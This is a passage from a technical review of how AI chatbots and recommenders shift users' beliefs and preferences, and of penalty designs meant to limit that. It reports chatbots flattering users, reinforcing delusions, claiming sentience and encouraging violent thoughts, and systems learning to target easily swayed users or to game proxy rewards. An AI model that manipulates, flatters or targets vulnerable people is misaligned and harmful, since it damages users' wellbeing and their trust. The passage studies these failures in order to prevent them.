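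Sharma and colleagues used a model trained to predict preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to bring out this behaviour. The share of harmful answers changed little. Such a model seems safer as a reward than raw user ratings, though it doesn't remove the problem.

Newer models also respond much better to people in obvious crisis. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI systems, using 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But the models in the 2024 experiments also started out mostly safe, and the evaluation didn't test what further training on user ratings would do to the newest models.

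### How often conversations show distorted beliefs, dependence or crisis

Companies and hospitals have begun to count people who may be at risk. OpenAI published its figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Sharma and colleagues drew theirs from a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 patients at a US medical centre.

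| Source | Sign of risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% of conversations |
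| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% of conversations |
| Bergson and colleagues | Notes describing chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% of patients |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a user may have many conversations and a doctor may never hear about any of them. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change its figures considerably. Still, ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000 people.

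Even within one service, the risk varies by topic, which an overall average doesn't show. About 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. People in distress may also use chatbots for personal matters more than others do. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe distress.

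None of these figures measures susceptibility, since someone in crisis may get good advice and follow it, while someone who shows no distress may be easy to persuade. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more vulnerable users more often showed both the potential for distortion and signs that it had happened. But the same language model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so one rating may have affected the other.

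### Why one person's susceptibility is hard to estimate

Rare types are hard to recognise even with an accurate test. Suppose a test correctly classifies 99% of people with signs of psychosis or mania and 99% of people without them. If 0.07% of users have such signs, only about one in 15 of the people flagged will have them. Among 800 million users, the test would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week. OpenAI describes this trade-off for its own detection systems, saying it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

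Another difficulty is that susceptibility becomes visible only when something influences the person. In the earlier example, 2% of users shift by 5 units and the rest don't move. Suppose the designer can measure each shift only with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, and one user appears to have shifted by 5.

The designer's conclusion should depend on how they think susceptibility varies. If they know there are two types, the chance that this user is susceptible is 32%, and the best estimate of how far the same influence would move them again is 1.6. If they instead assume a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the estimate is only 0.6. After a second apparent shift of 5, the estimates are 4.6 and 1.1 respectively. Such susceptible people are almost impossible under the bell curve, so a designer who assumes it attributes most of the apparent shifts to error. More observations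 of this user would eventually correct the estimate, but each one requires exposing them to the influence again.

A person's susceptibility also varies by topic and over time. In the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, the head of the university's psychiatry department explains that psychosis often starts when someone who is already vulnerable goes through a break-up, a bereavement or a similar event. A record of that person from the month before might look ordinary.

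The hospital data support the same conclusion. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had got worse with chatbot use, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose notes mentioned harmless uses of AI. Bergson and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in earlier hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. With so few patients, the study could have missed real differences, but it doesn't support the idea that a patient's history is enough to identify those at risk.

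Research on persuasion has concentrated on average effects, and differences between those averages are a poor guide to differences between people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results differed substantially between studies, possibly because of the topic or how interactive the conversation was. This suggests that someone's susceptibility to an argument about tax may not predict their susceptibility to one about health. But results can differ between studies even when everyone within each study responds identically, so this variation doesn't show how many people are unusually easy to persuade.

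### Penalties that look beyond the average

Penalizing the mean of squared shifts gives large individual shifts more weight. So does a per-person limit, which might allow each user to shift by 1 unit and penalize anything beyond that. A third option penalizes the average shift among the worst-affected fraction of users. Banks use this measure, called expected shortfall, for their largest losses.

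When each person's shift is known perfectly, all three clearly distinguish the two policies. The last two columns of the table show the results when each measured shift has the same random error as before, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Penalty | 2% shift by 5 | Everyone shifts by 0.1 | 2% shift by 5, with errors | Everyone shifts by 0.1, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the mean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
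| Mean of squares | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 4.01 |
| Average excess over a limit of 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Average among the most-shifted 2% | 5 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The first penalty is easy to estimate because errors cancel in an average over many people, but it is useless here because the average also hides large shifts in a few of them. In the other penalties, errors accumulate. For example, the people who appear to have shifted most are often those whose shifts are most overestimated, so the top 2% appear to have moved by almost 5 units even when nobody moved by more than 0.1. The penalties still rank the two policies correctly, but only because the errors are the same size under both. If one policy made preferences harder to measure, it would look more manipulative than it was.

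A designer who knows the size of the error can correct the mean of squares by subtracting the error's square, 4. A per-person limit is harder to correct because it has to be right about each user. At a limit of 1, errors alone would put 62% of unaffected users over it. Raising the limit to 5 would spare nearly all of them, but it would miss half of the users who really shifted by 5, and fewer than half of the users it flagged would have really shifted. A limit would also restrict people who change a lot for good reasons, such as someone recovering from an addiction.

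The penalty on the worst-affected fraction requires someone to choose the fraction. If it is 10% instead of 2%, the true figure for the first policy falls from 5 to 1, because most of the people in the average haven't moved. The average can therefore still hide a large effect on a group smaller than the chosen fraction. Nobody knows in advance how rare the most susceptible people are, so it would make sense to compute the penalty for several fractions.

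Better data would improve all of these penalties. A random sample of 10,000 users contains about 200 people of a type that makes up 2% of the population, but only about seven of a type that makes up 0.07%. Researchers can instead look for the people most likely to be affected. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that general collections of chat logs miss the long conversations and emotional dynamics of vulnerable users.

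In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people, many recruited through a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. When users mentioned violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

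Such a sample shows what harmed people's conversations look like, which a random sample of the same size almost certainly could not. But it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people were more susceptible than others or had used a worse chatbot. Bergson and colleagues' comparison patients partly address this problem. Sampling known patients would still leave out people who haven't yet had their first crisis, and it would be wrong to expose vulnerable people to manipulation to measure how they respond. Simulations like Transluce's avoid that harm, but they again rely on simulated people.

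Companies can also build a separate version for a whole group, such as teenagers. This requires knowing less about each person, but it doesn't guarantee that the version is safe for them. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. Age is also a crude guide to susceptibility, which varies a great deal among teenagers.

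### Protecting susceptible people or targeting them

Every per-person remedy needs an estimate of how easily someone can be influenced, and a system could use the same estimate to influence people. In the earlier example with ratings, a harmful reply raised the expected rating only if the system had a cue at least 82 times as common among gameable users as among others. A safety classifier that flagged 90% of gameable users and 1% of the rest would provide such a cue, because its warning would be 90 times as common among gameable users. A system trained on user ratings could learn to target these users if it were given the warnings meant to protect them.

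There is still a strong case for detection. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) tells of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. A chatbot may be the only one able to notice such a risk. Detection can also miss risks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, and that the company is researching protection that carries over from one chat to the next.

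That kind of protection requires keeping sensitive information about people. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they couldn't track how anyone changed over time, which a per-person penalty would have to do. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The study could reveal warning signs that neither source shows alone, but a company using this method on all its users would need access to some of their most private information. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team of human reviewers can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read, and that one worker felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

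In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) accepts that personalisation brings a risk of manipulation but considers it manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone. Uniform limits work well for some behaviour. For example, a rule against lying about failed bookings protects gullible users without anyone having to identify them and without disadvantaging other users. Uniform limits work less well where the right answer depends on the person. Enthusiasm about a risky business plan may be welcome to most people but dangerous to someone in a manic episode.

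In those cases, a designer could keep the susceptibility estimate in a separate component that can only make the system more cautious, and never give the system the estimate to use in choosing messages. But the 2024 experiments show that a model can learn to recognise gameable users from conversation alone, so hiding the estimate doesn't remove the incentive to target them. The designer has to change the reward first, for example by leaving out raw user ratings.

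An auditor can check for targeting without collecting private data by giving the system two invented users who differ only in a sign of vulnerability, then comparing its replies. When Williams and colleagues did this, their model encouraged one user and advised the other properly. The audit finds only the cues that the auditor thinks to vary, so most auditors would have missed a cue such as a favourite colour.

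## Penalties designed to tolerate a wrong model

Every remedy so far depends on estimates that may be wrong in ways no test reveals. Some designs allow for such errors and are meant to limit the harm they cause. Each still relies on some assumption about people, and most gain safety by making the system less useful to its users.

### Assuming the worst model that fits

A designer who can't tell which of several models is right can score each policy under all of them and count only the lowest score. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of models that fit the data, $G_m(\pi)$ the engagement that model $m$ predicts for policy $\pi$, and $D_m(\pi)$ its shift penalty. The system then solves

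$$\max_\pi\;\min_{m\in\mathcal M}\;\bigl[G_m(\pi)-D_m(\pi)\bigr]$$

A user picked cooking 60% of the time before a month of cooking videos and 80% afterwards, and the platform is considering the same feed for a similar user. The feed may have made the first user like cooking more, it may have taught them how enjoyable the videos are, or they may have been taking up cooking anyway. With natural drift as the safe shift, the penalty is 0.98 per pick in the first case and zero in the other two. If the feed adds 0.5 to engagement in all three cases, its lowest score is −0.48, so a system using the worst-case rule keeps the ordinary feed. A designer who averaged over the explanations would use the cooking feed whenever the probability that it changes what the user likes was below about 0.51. Under the worst-case rule, the system rejects the feed even if that probability is one in a thousand, so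 a user who would only have learned how enjoyable the videos are doesn't get it either.

In return, the system can no longer exploit a flaw in one model if another model in the set lacks that flaw. In the earlier example, the system's model detected only 40% of the effect of videos that make viewers feel lonely, so the system favoured them. Adding a model that detects all of the effect removes the videos' advantage. The videos keep that advantage if every model in the set misses the effect.

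If the penalty has to cover literally every model that fits, it is infinite. Suppose the user's decisiveness was 1 in the first month. If it then fell to 0.5, their liking for cooking rose from 0.41 to 2.77, a shift of 2.37, and the shift grows without limit as decisiveness gets lower. Even a user who still picks cooking 60% of the time could have shifted by 0.41 if their decisiveness had halved. The designer therefore has to put limits on decisiveness, but clicks can't justify those limits, just as they couldn't justify a single value.

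A worst-case penalty can also create an incentive to influence people. In the earlier example, the person would naturally move by 0.3, but the model predicts 0.8. A designer who allows for both forecasts might penalize the distance between the measured shift and whichever forecast is further from it. The penalty is then 0.5 if the system leaves the person alone or pushes them by 0.5, but only 0.25 if it pushes them by 0.25, so the system is rewarded for moving the person halfway. As with a single wrong forecast, the incentive disappears if each model supplies both of the shifts being compared.

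### Caution about unfamiliar feeds

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only a fixed set of records. A policy can look good just because there is too little data to reveal its flaws, so these methods are usually pessimistic, meaning that they keep the policy close to the records or lower its estimated value where records are scarce. One way to find those places is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere.

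For a shift penalty, pessimism means assuming a larger shift. Suppose five networks all predict a shift of about 0.1 for a familiar feed, but predict 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for an unusual one. Basing the penalty on the highest prediction gives the unusual feed a large penalty, whereas a single network that predicts no shift where it lacks data would have made that feed look safest. However, the system also avoids unusual feeds that are harmless, so it never collects the data that would show they are harmless.

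The method works only for errors on which the networks disagree. Five networks trained on the same clicks with the same choice model would all estimate the move from 60% to 80% as a shift of 0.98. Formenti and colleagues looked for errors by finding where preference models disagreed, and missed about half of them. A designer could instead train the networks under different assumptions, such as constant decisiveness for one and constant tastes for another. The designer would then have to choose which assumptions to include, as with the worst-case set.

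A familiar feed isn't necessarily safe, either. If a platform has run a manipulative feed for years, it will have the most data on that feed, and caution about the unfamiliar will favour keeping it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) distinguishes the problem of gaps in the data, which affects offline reinforcement learning, from the problem it studies, in which the rewards themselves are wrong.

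### Staying close to a trusted policy

Their remedy is to compare the system with a policy that someone has reason to trust. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the designer rewards average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys, but a system that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the link between speed and journey time was untested in that situation.

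Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the measured reward $\tilde R$ has a correlation $r$ with the true one across the situations and actions that arise under the trusted policy. Let $\mu_\pi(x)$ be how often policy $\pi$ produces a combination $x$ of situation and action, and $\mu_0(x)$ the same for the trusted policy. The system maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_x\frac{\mu_\pi(x)^2}{\mu_0(x)}-1$$

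where $J$ is the average measured reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation under the trusted policy. They prove that if this objective exceeds what the trusted policy scores, the true reward has improved as well. The weaker the correlation, the closer the system has to stay.

Suppose a trusted feed shows dull videos 49.5% of the time, good ones 49.5% and the loneliness-inducing ones 1%. A dull video has a measured score and a true value of 0, and a good one has 1 for both. A loneliness-inducing video has a measured score of 2 because the model leaves out most of its effect, but its true value is −2. The correlation between measured score and true value is 0.73 under the trusted feed.

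| Rule | Share of lonely videos | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted feed | 1% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Highest measured score | 100% | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Penalty for departing from the trusted feed | 4.8% | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| Quantilisation, top 50% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Quantilisation, top 10% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Quantilisation, top 1% | 100% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

Quantilisation, which Taylor proposed in 2016, is a simpler way to limit how far the system departs from the trusted policy. The system ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by measured score, then samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping the trusted policy's relative probabilities. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. The rule needs no estimate of $r$, but the designer has to choose $q$ without knowing how rare the harmful options are, and the table shows how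 much the results depend on that choice. At reasonable settings, both methods improved on the trusted feed but also showed more lonely videos. If the limit covers only the overall mix of videos, the system could send all the lonely ones to the few users who respond most.

The designer also has to choose whether to compare policies by their actions or by the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the trusted one takes similar actions, but patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that limiting differences in actions can't, in general, guarantee any true improvement. A feed that differs only slightly each day could likewise change someone's tastes a lot, so the limit has to cover the situations people end up in, including their preferences.

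Preferences are hidden, so a designer can't count how often each one occurs, but could compare whole histories of slates and clicks instead. Given the same history, each possible preference has the same probability under either policy, provided both policies saw nothing else. Limiting how much the distribution of histories can differ between policies therefore restricts preference change without any model of preferences. But the limit soon becomes too strict to use as histories get longer. If a policy shows some kind of video 20% of the time instead of 10%, independently at each step, the $\chi^2$ divergence between the distributions of histories is 0.11 after one step, 1.9 after ten and about 38,000 after a hundred.

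Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on problems where they knew the true reward. The table gives true rewards. Higher is better, and the values for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | No limit | Limit on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
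| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The limit prevented disaster in all three. It allowed about 85% of the possible improvement in the first two, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where good policies are evidently far from the trusted one. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best. Someone penalising preference shifts never sees the true score, so they couldn't search for that strength in the same way, and they can't measure $r$.

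Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, connect these limits to the worst-case approach. They ask how badly a policy could do under any true reward that has correlation $r$ with the measured one. If $a$ is the policy's gain in measured reward over the trusted policy, in standard deviations, its true gain is at least

$$r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}$$

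standard deviations of the true reward. In the example with videos, showing only good ones truly gains 0.53 over the trusted feed. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees 0.18 of that, and this one guarantees 0.23. The two formulas are positive for exactly the same policies, so the newer one promises more without clearing any policy that the older one would not.

Neither provides any information about what the trusted policy never does, because a correlation measured under that policy doesn't restrict rewards for other behavior. Liu and colleagues also give a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which shows the designer which features the policy is most exposed to. To use it for preference shifts, the designer would have to list the ways a feed might change someone. In five simulated environments, both versions did better in the worst case than the earlier method.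 All of these experiments, from 2024 and 2026, test badly specified rewards, and none involves people whose preferences change.

### Safe regions and caps on influence

A penalty on preference shifts can also measure distance from a reference course of preferences. Carroll and colleagues proposed such references, called safe shifts, in 2022. When a designer uses several safe shifts, the way they are combined determines which errors the penalty tolerates. Carroll and colleagues add up the distances, so their objective still penalizes a user's departure from their initial tastes even when those tastes drift exactly as they would under random recommendations.

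A designer could instead define a range of safe shifts and penalize only shifts outside it. If natural drift may be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, a person who moves by 0.3 when left alone incurs no penalty, so the penalty no longer gives the system a reason to push them. But pushing them to 0.8 incurs no penalty either, and a system that gains engagement from the push will make it. Widening the range tolerates larger forecasting errors but also allows more manipulation. Dean and Morgenstern's recommender is at the other extreme. It holds tastes at a single point, which allows no forecasting error and no manipulation.

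*Constructive Alignment* proposes hard limits in place of a charge. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at step $t$ between the average preferences expected under the system and those expected under a reference policy. A policy is allowed only if

$$\sum_t\Delta_t\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Delta_t\le\delta\ \text{ for every } t$$

The reference can vary with the purpose. For a tutoring system it might be a human tutor, so that ordinary teaching doesn't count as undue influence.

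A cap on the detected preference shift applies no matter how much engagement a larger shift would produce. Even if the model detects only 40% of an effect, a cap of 0.1 on the detected shift limits the real one to 0.25. The protection fails only for influence that the model misses entirely.

The specific limits need more work, though. *Constructive Alignment* presents $\delta$ as a limit on speed, but $\Delta_t$ is the total gap at step $t$, so a person could move the full permitted distance in one step. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step. If the sum is limited to 1, a permanent shift of 0.1 reaches that limit after ten steps, even if the person has simply learned something and remembered it. Because $\Delta_t$ compares averages, opposite shifts in different people cancel, which a tail-based penalty would avoid. The proposal is purely formal, with no experiments.

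### Policies that every version of a person would accept

All of these designs measure how far a person moves. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues proposed a condition that does not. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ when every step is scored using preference state $\theta$, and $\Theta$ contains every preference state the person could reach under some policy. A policy therefore passes only if the person would like it at least as much as inaction in every one of these states. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any state without making it worse for another.

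Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career or do nothing. The Taylor who becomes a cook would rather have been persuaded to cook, and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would rather have been persuaded to teach, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, consider staying undecided the worst outcome. The condition therefore rules out doing nothing. It permits persuasion towards either career, so a platform that earns more from cooking videos could push Taylor towards cooking and still satisfy it.

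The condition also blocks a kind of influence that real-time reward encourages. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and being nudged at 0. After a nudge they are easier to please, and rate the same things at 25 and 20. In either state, they would rather be left alone. But over three steps, nudging twice and then stopping gives a real-time reward of $0+20+25=45$, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. Unambiguous desirability rules out the nudges. It compares ratings only within each state, so it doesn't need the disputed common scale.

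The designer also doesn't have to decide which preference state is the right one, or how likely each is. When the system met Bob as a conspiracy theorist, its best plan under the path-specific objective depended on the probability $q$ that he would remain one if left alone. Under this condition, any policy that might push conspiracy theories at him fails for every $q$ below 1, because the original Bob loses 110 with each push. If $q$ is exactly 1 and nothing else could change him back, the original Bob is unreachable, so he drops off the list and constant pushing becomes the best policy. The condition therefore depends on whether a preference state is possible but not on how likely it is, and it is hard to tell from data whether a state is impossible or only unlikely.

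The designer still needs the full list of reachable states, the ratings in each, and a forecast of the policy's effects, including how the person responds. Leaving a state off the list can let a harmful policy pass. Adding a doubtful state is safe, but may rule out more policies. If an action has an independent 90% chance of being acceptable in each of 20 states, it has a 12% chance of being acceptable in all of them.

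Inaction is often the only policy left because an objection from any one reachable self is enough to veto an action, and influence matters most where a person's possible selves disagree. As under the ban on any departure from natural drift, Bob is safe but Diana gets no help from her personal trainer. *Constructive Alignment* argues that the criterion is trivial because inaction always passes. This slightly overstates the problem, as Taylor's case shows, but Carroll and colleagues agree that the criterion is very conservative. Where only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That makes sense for a feed that converts people to conspiracy theories, but is less convincing for a trainer whom people hire to make them do what they don't feel like doing. The examples are all small and invented, and Carroll and colleagues expect this objective to be among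 the hardest of theirs to optimise.

### Building no model of people

Another way to avoid errors in the model is not to build one. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that safety researchers should put more effort into AI systems that contain no models of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. Their argument concerns very capable general-purpose systems, but much of it applies to preference shifts.

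One of their arguments is that a system's work is easier to check when the system knows little about the people checking it. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and the plan looks good to reviewers. This is strong evidence that the plan is good if the system knows a great deal about transport and nothing about reviewers, but if it has also learned what reviewers approve of, the plan may only look good. In their analogy, such a system is like a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. Similarly, a recommender trained against a preference-dynamics model will tend to look harmless to an auditor who uses a similar model.

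Their other main worry is coding mistakes. A sign error that reverses the goal of a puzzle-solving system probably just makes it useless. The same error in a shift penalty would reward the system for changing people's preferences, and the system would already have the best available forecasts of how to do so. Even without an error, a model that predicts Bob's conversion can also help to plan it.

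Kumar and Garrabrant concede that such systems would be hard to put to use, because most of what people want from AI is difficult to specify without referring to people. Even tasks that don't mention people can contain information about them. A transport network is designed for passengers, for example, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) disagree, arguing that ignoring influence does not prevent it. They compare ignoring it to trying to make an algorithm fair by hiding sensitive characteristics such as race, which other data may reveal. Most systems that deal with people will change people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it. A system that learned only reward totals still picked up part of Bob's preference dynamics, and without an explicit model the designer would have had no way to notice. They add that anyone who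 wants to manipulate people can reward a system for doing so without a theory of preference change.

This reply seems decisive for recommenders and chatbots, since they are trained on people's reactions. Kumar and Garrabrant's position is stronger for systems that prove theorems or design materials, which can do much of their work while knowing little about anyone. Their argument also suggests a compromise for recommenders and chatbots. They expect less distortion when people reject finished systems than when training optimises against human judgement. A designer could therefore keep the preference-dynamics model out of training and use it only to check a few candidates. The best-scoring of these will usually be much less overrated than a system trained against the model. Training would then need some other protection, such as a fixed-state baseline, or every candidate might be manipulative.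 If the designer keeps rejecting candidates and trying again, the check gradually becomes a training target.

### Which errors each design survives

| Design | Errors it survives | Errors it does not survive | What its proponents tested it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over several models | Those that at least one model in the set avoids | Those that all the models share | Badly specified rewards (Liu and colleagues) |
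| Ensemble with pessimism | Random errors where data are scarce | Shared assumptions, and past feeds that were manipulative | Offline learning in general |
| Limit on departure from a trusted policy | Wrong scores for things the trusted policy rarely does | Wrong scores for things it does often | Traffic, pandemic, glucose and chatbot simulations (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
| Safe-shift region | Forecasts of natural drift that are wrong by less than the region's width | Undetected influence | Simulated preference change, with distances added up (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) |
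| Cap on influence | Partial underestimates of the response to the system | Influence the model misses entirely | Nothing yet in the proposal (*Constructive Alignment*) |
| Unambiguous desirability | Wrong probabilities of reaching each preference state | A missing state, or wrong ratings in one | Small invented examples (Carroll and colleagues, 2024) |
| No model of people | Errors in an explicit model | Influence the system learns by itself | Argument only (Kumar and Garrabrant) |

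These designs fail in different places, so a designer can combine some of them. For example, a cap on influence needs a model that detects at least part of every effect. Limiting the system to what a trusted feed already does makes this easier, because the model then has data on everything the system may show. But each added restriction rules out more policies, and those that remain are closer to the default. Most of the designs assume that the default does people little harm. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommender chose at random, and a platform whose trusted feed is last year's feed may have much less reason to be confident that its default does little harm.
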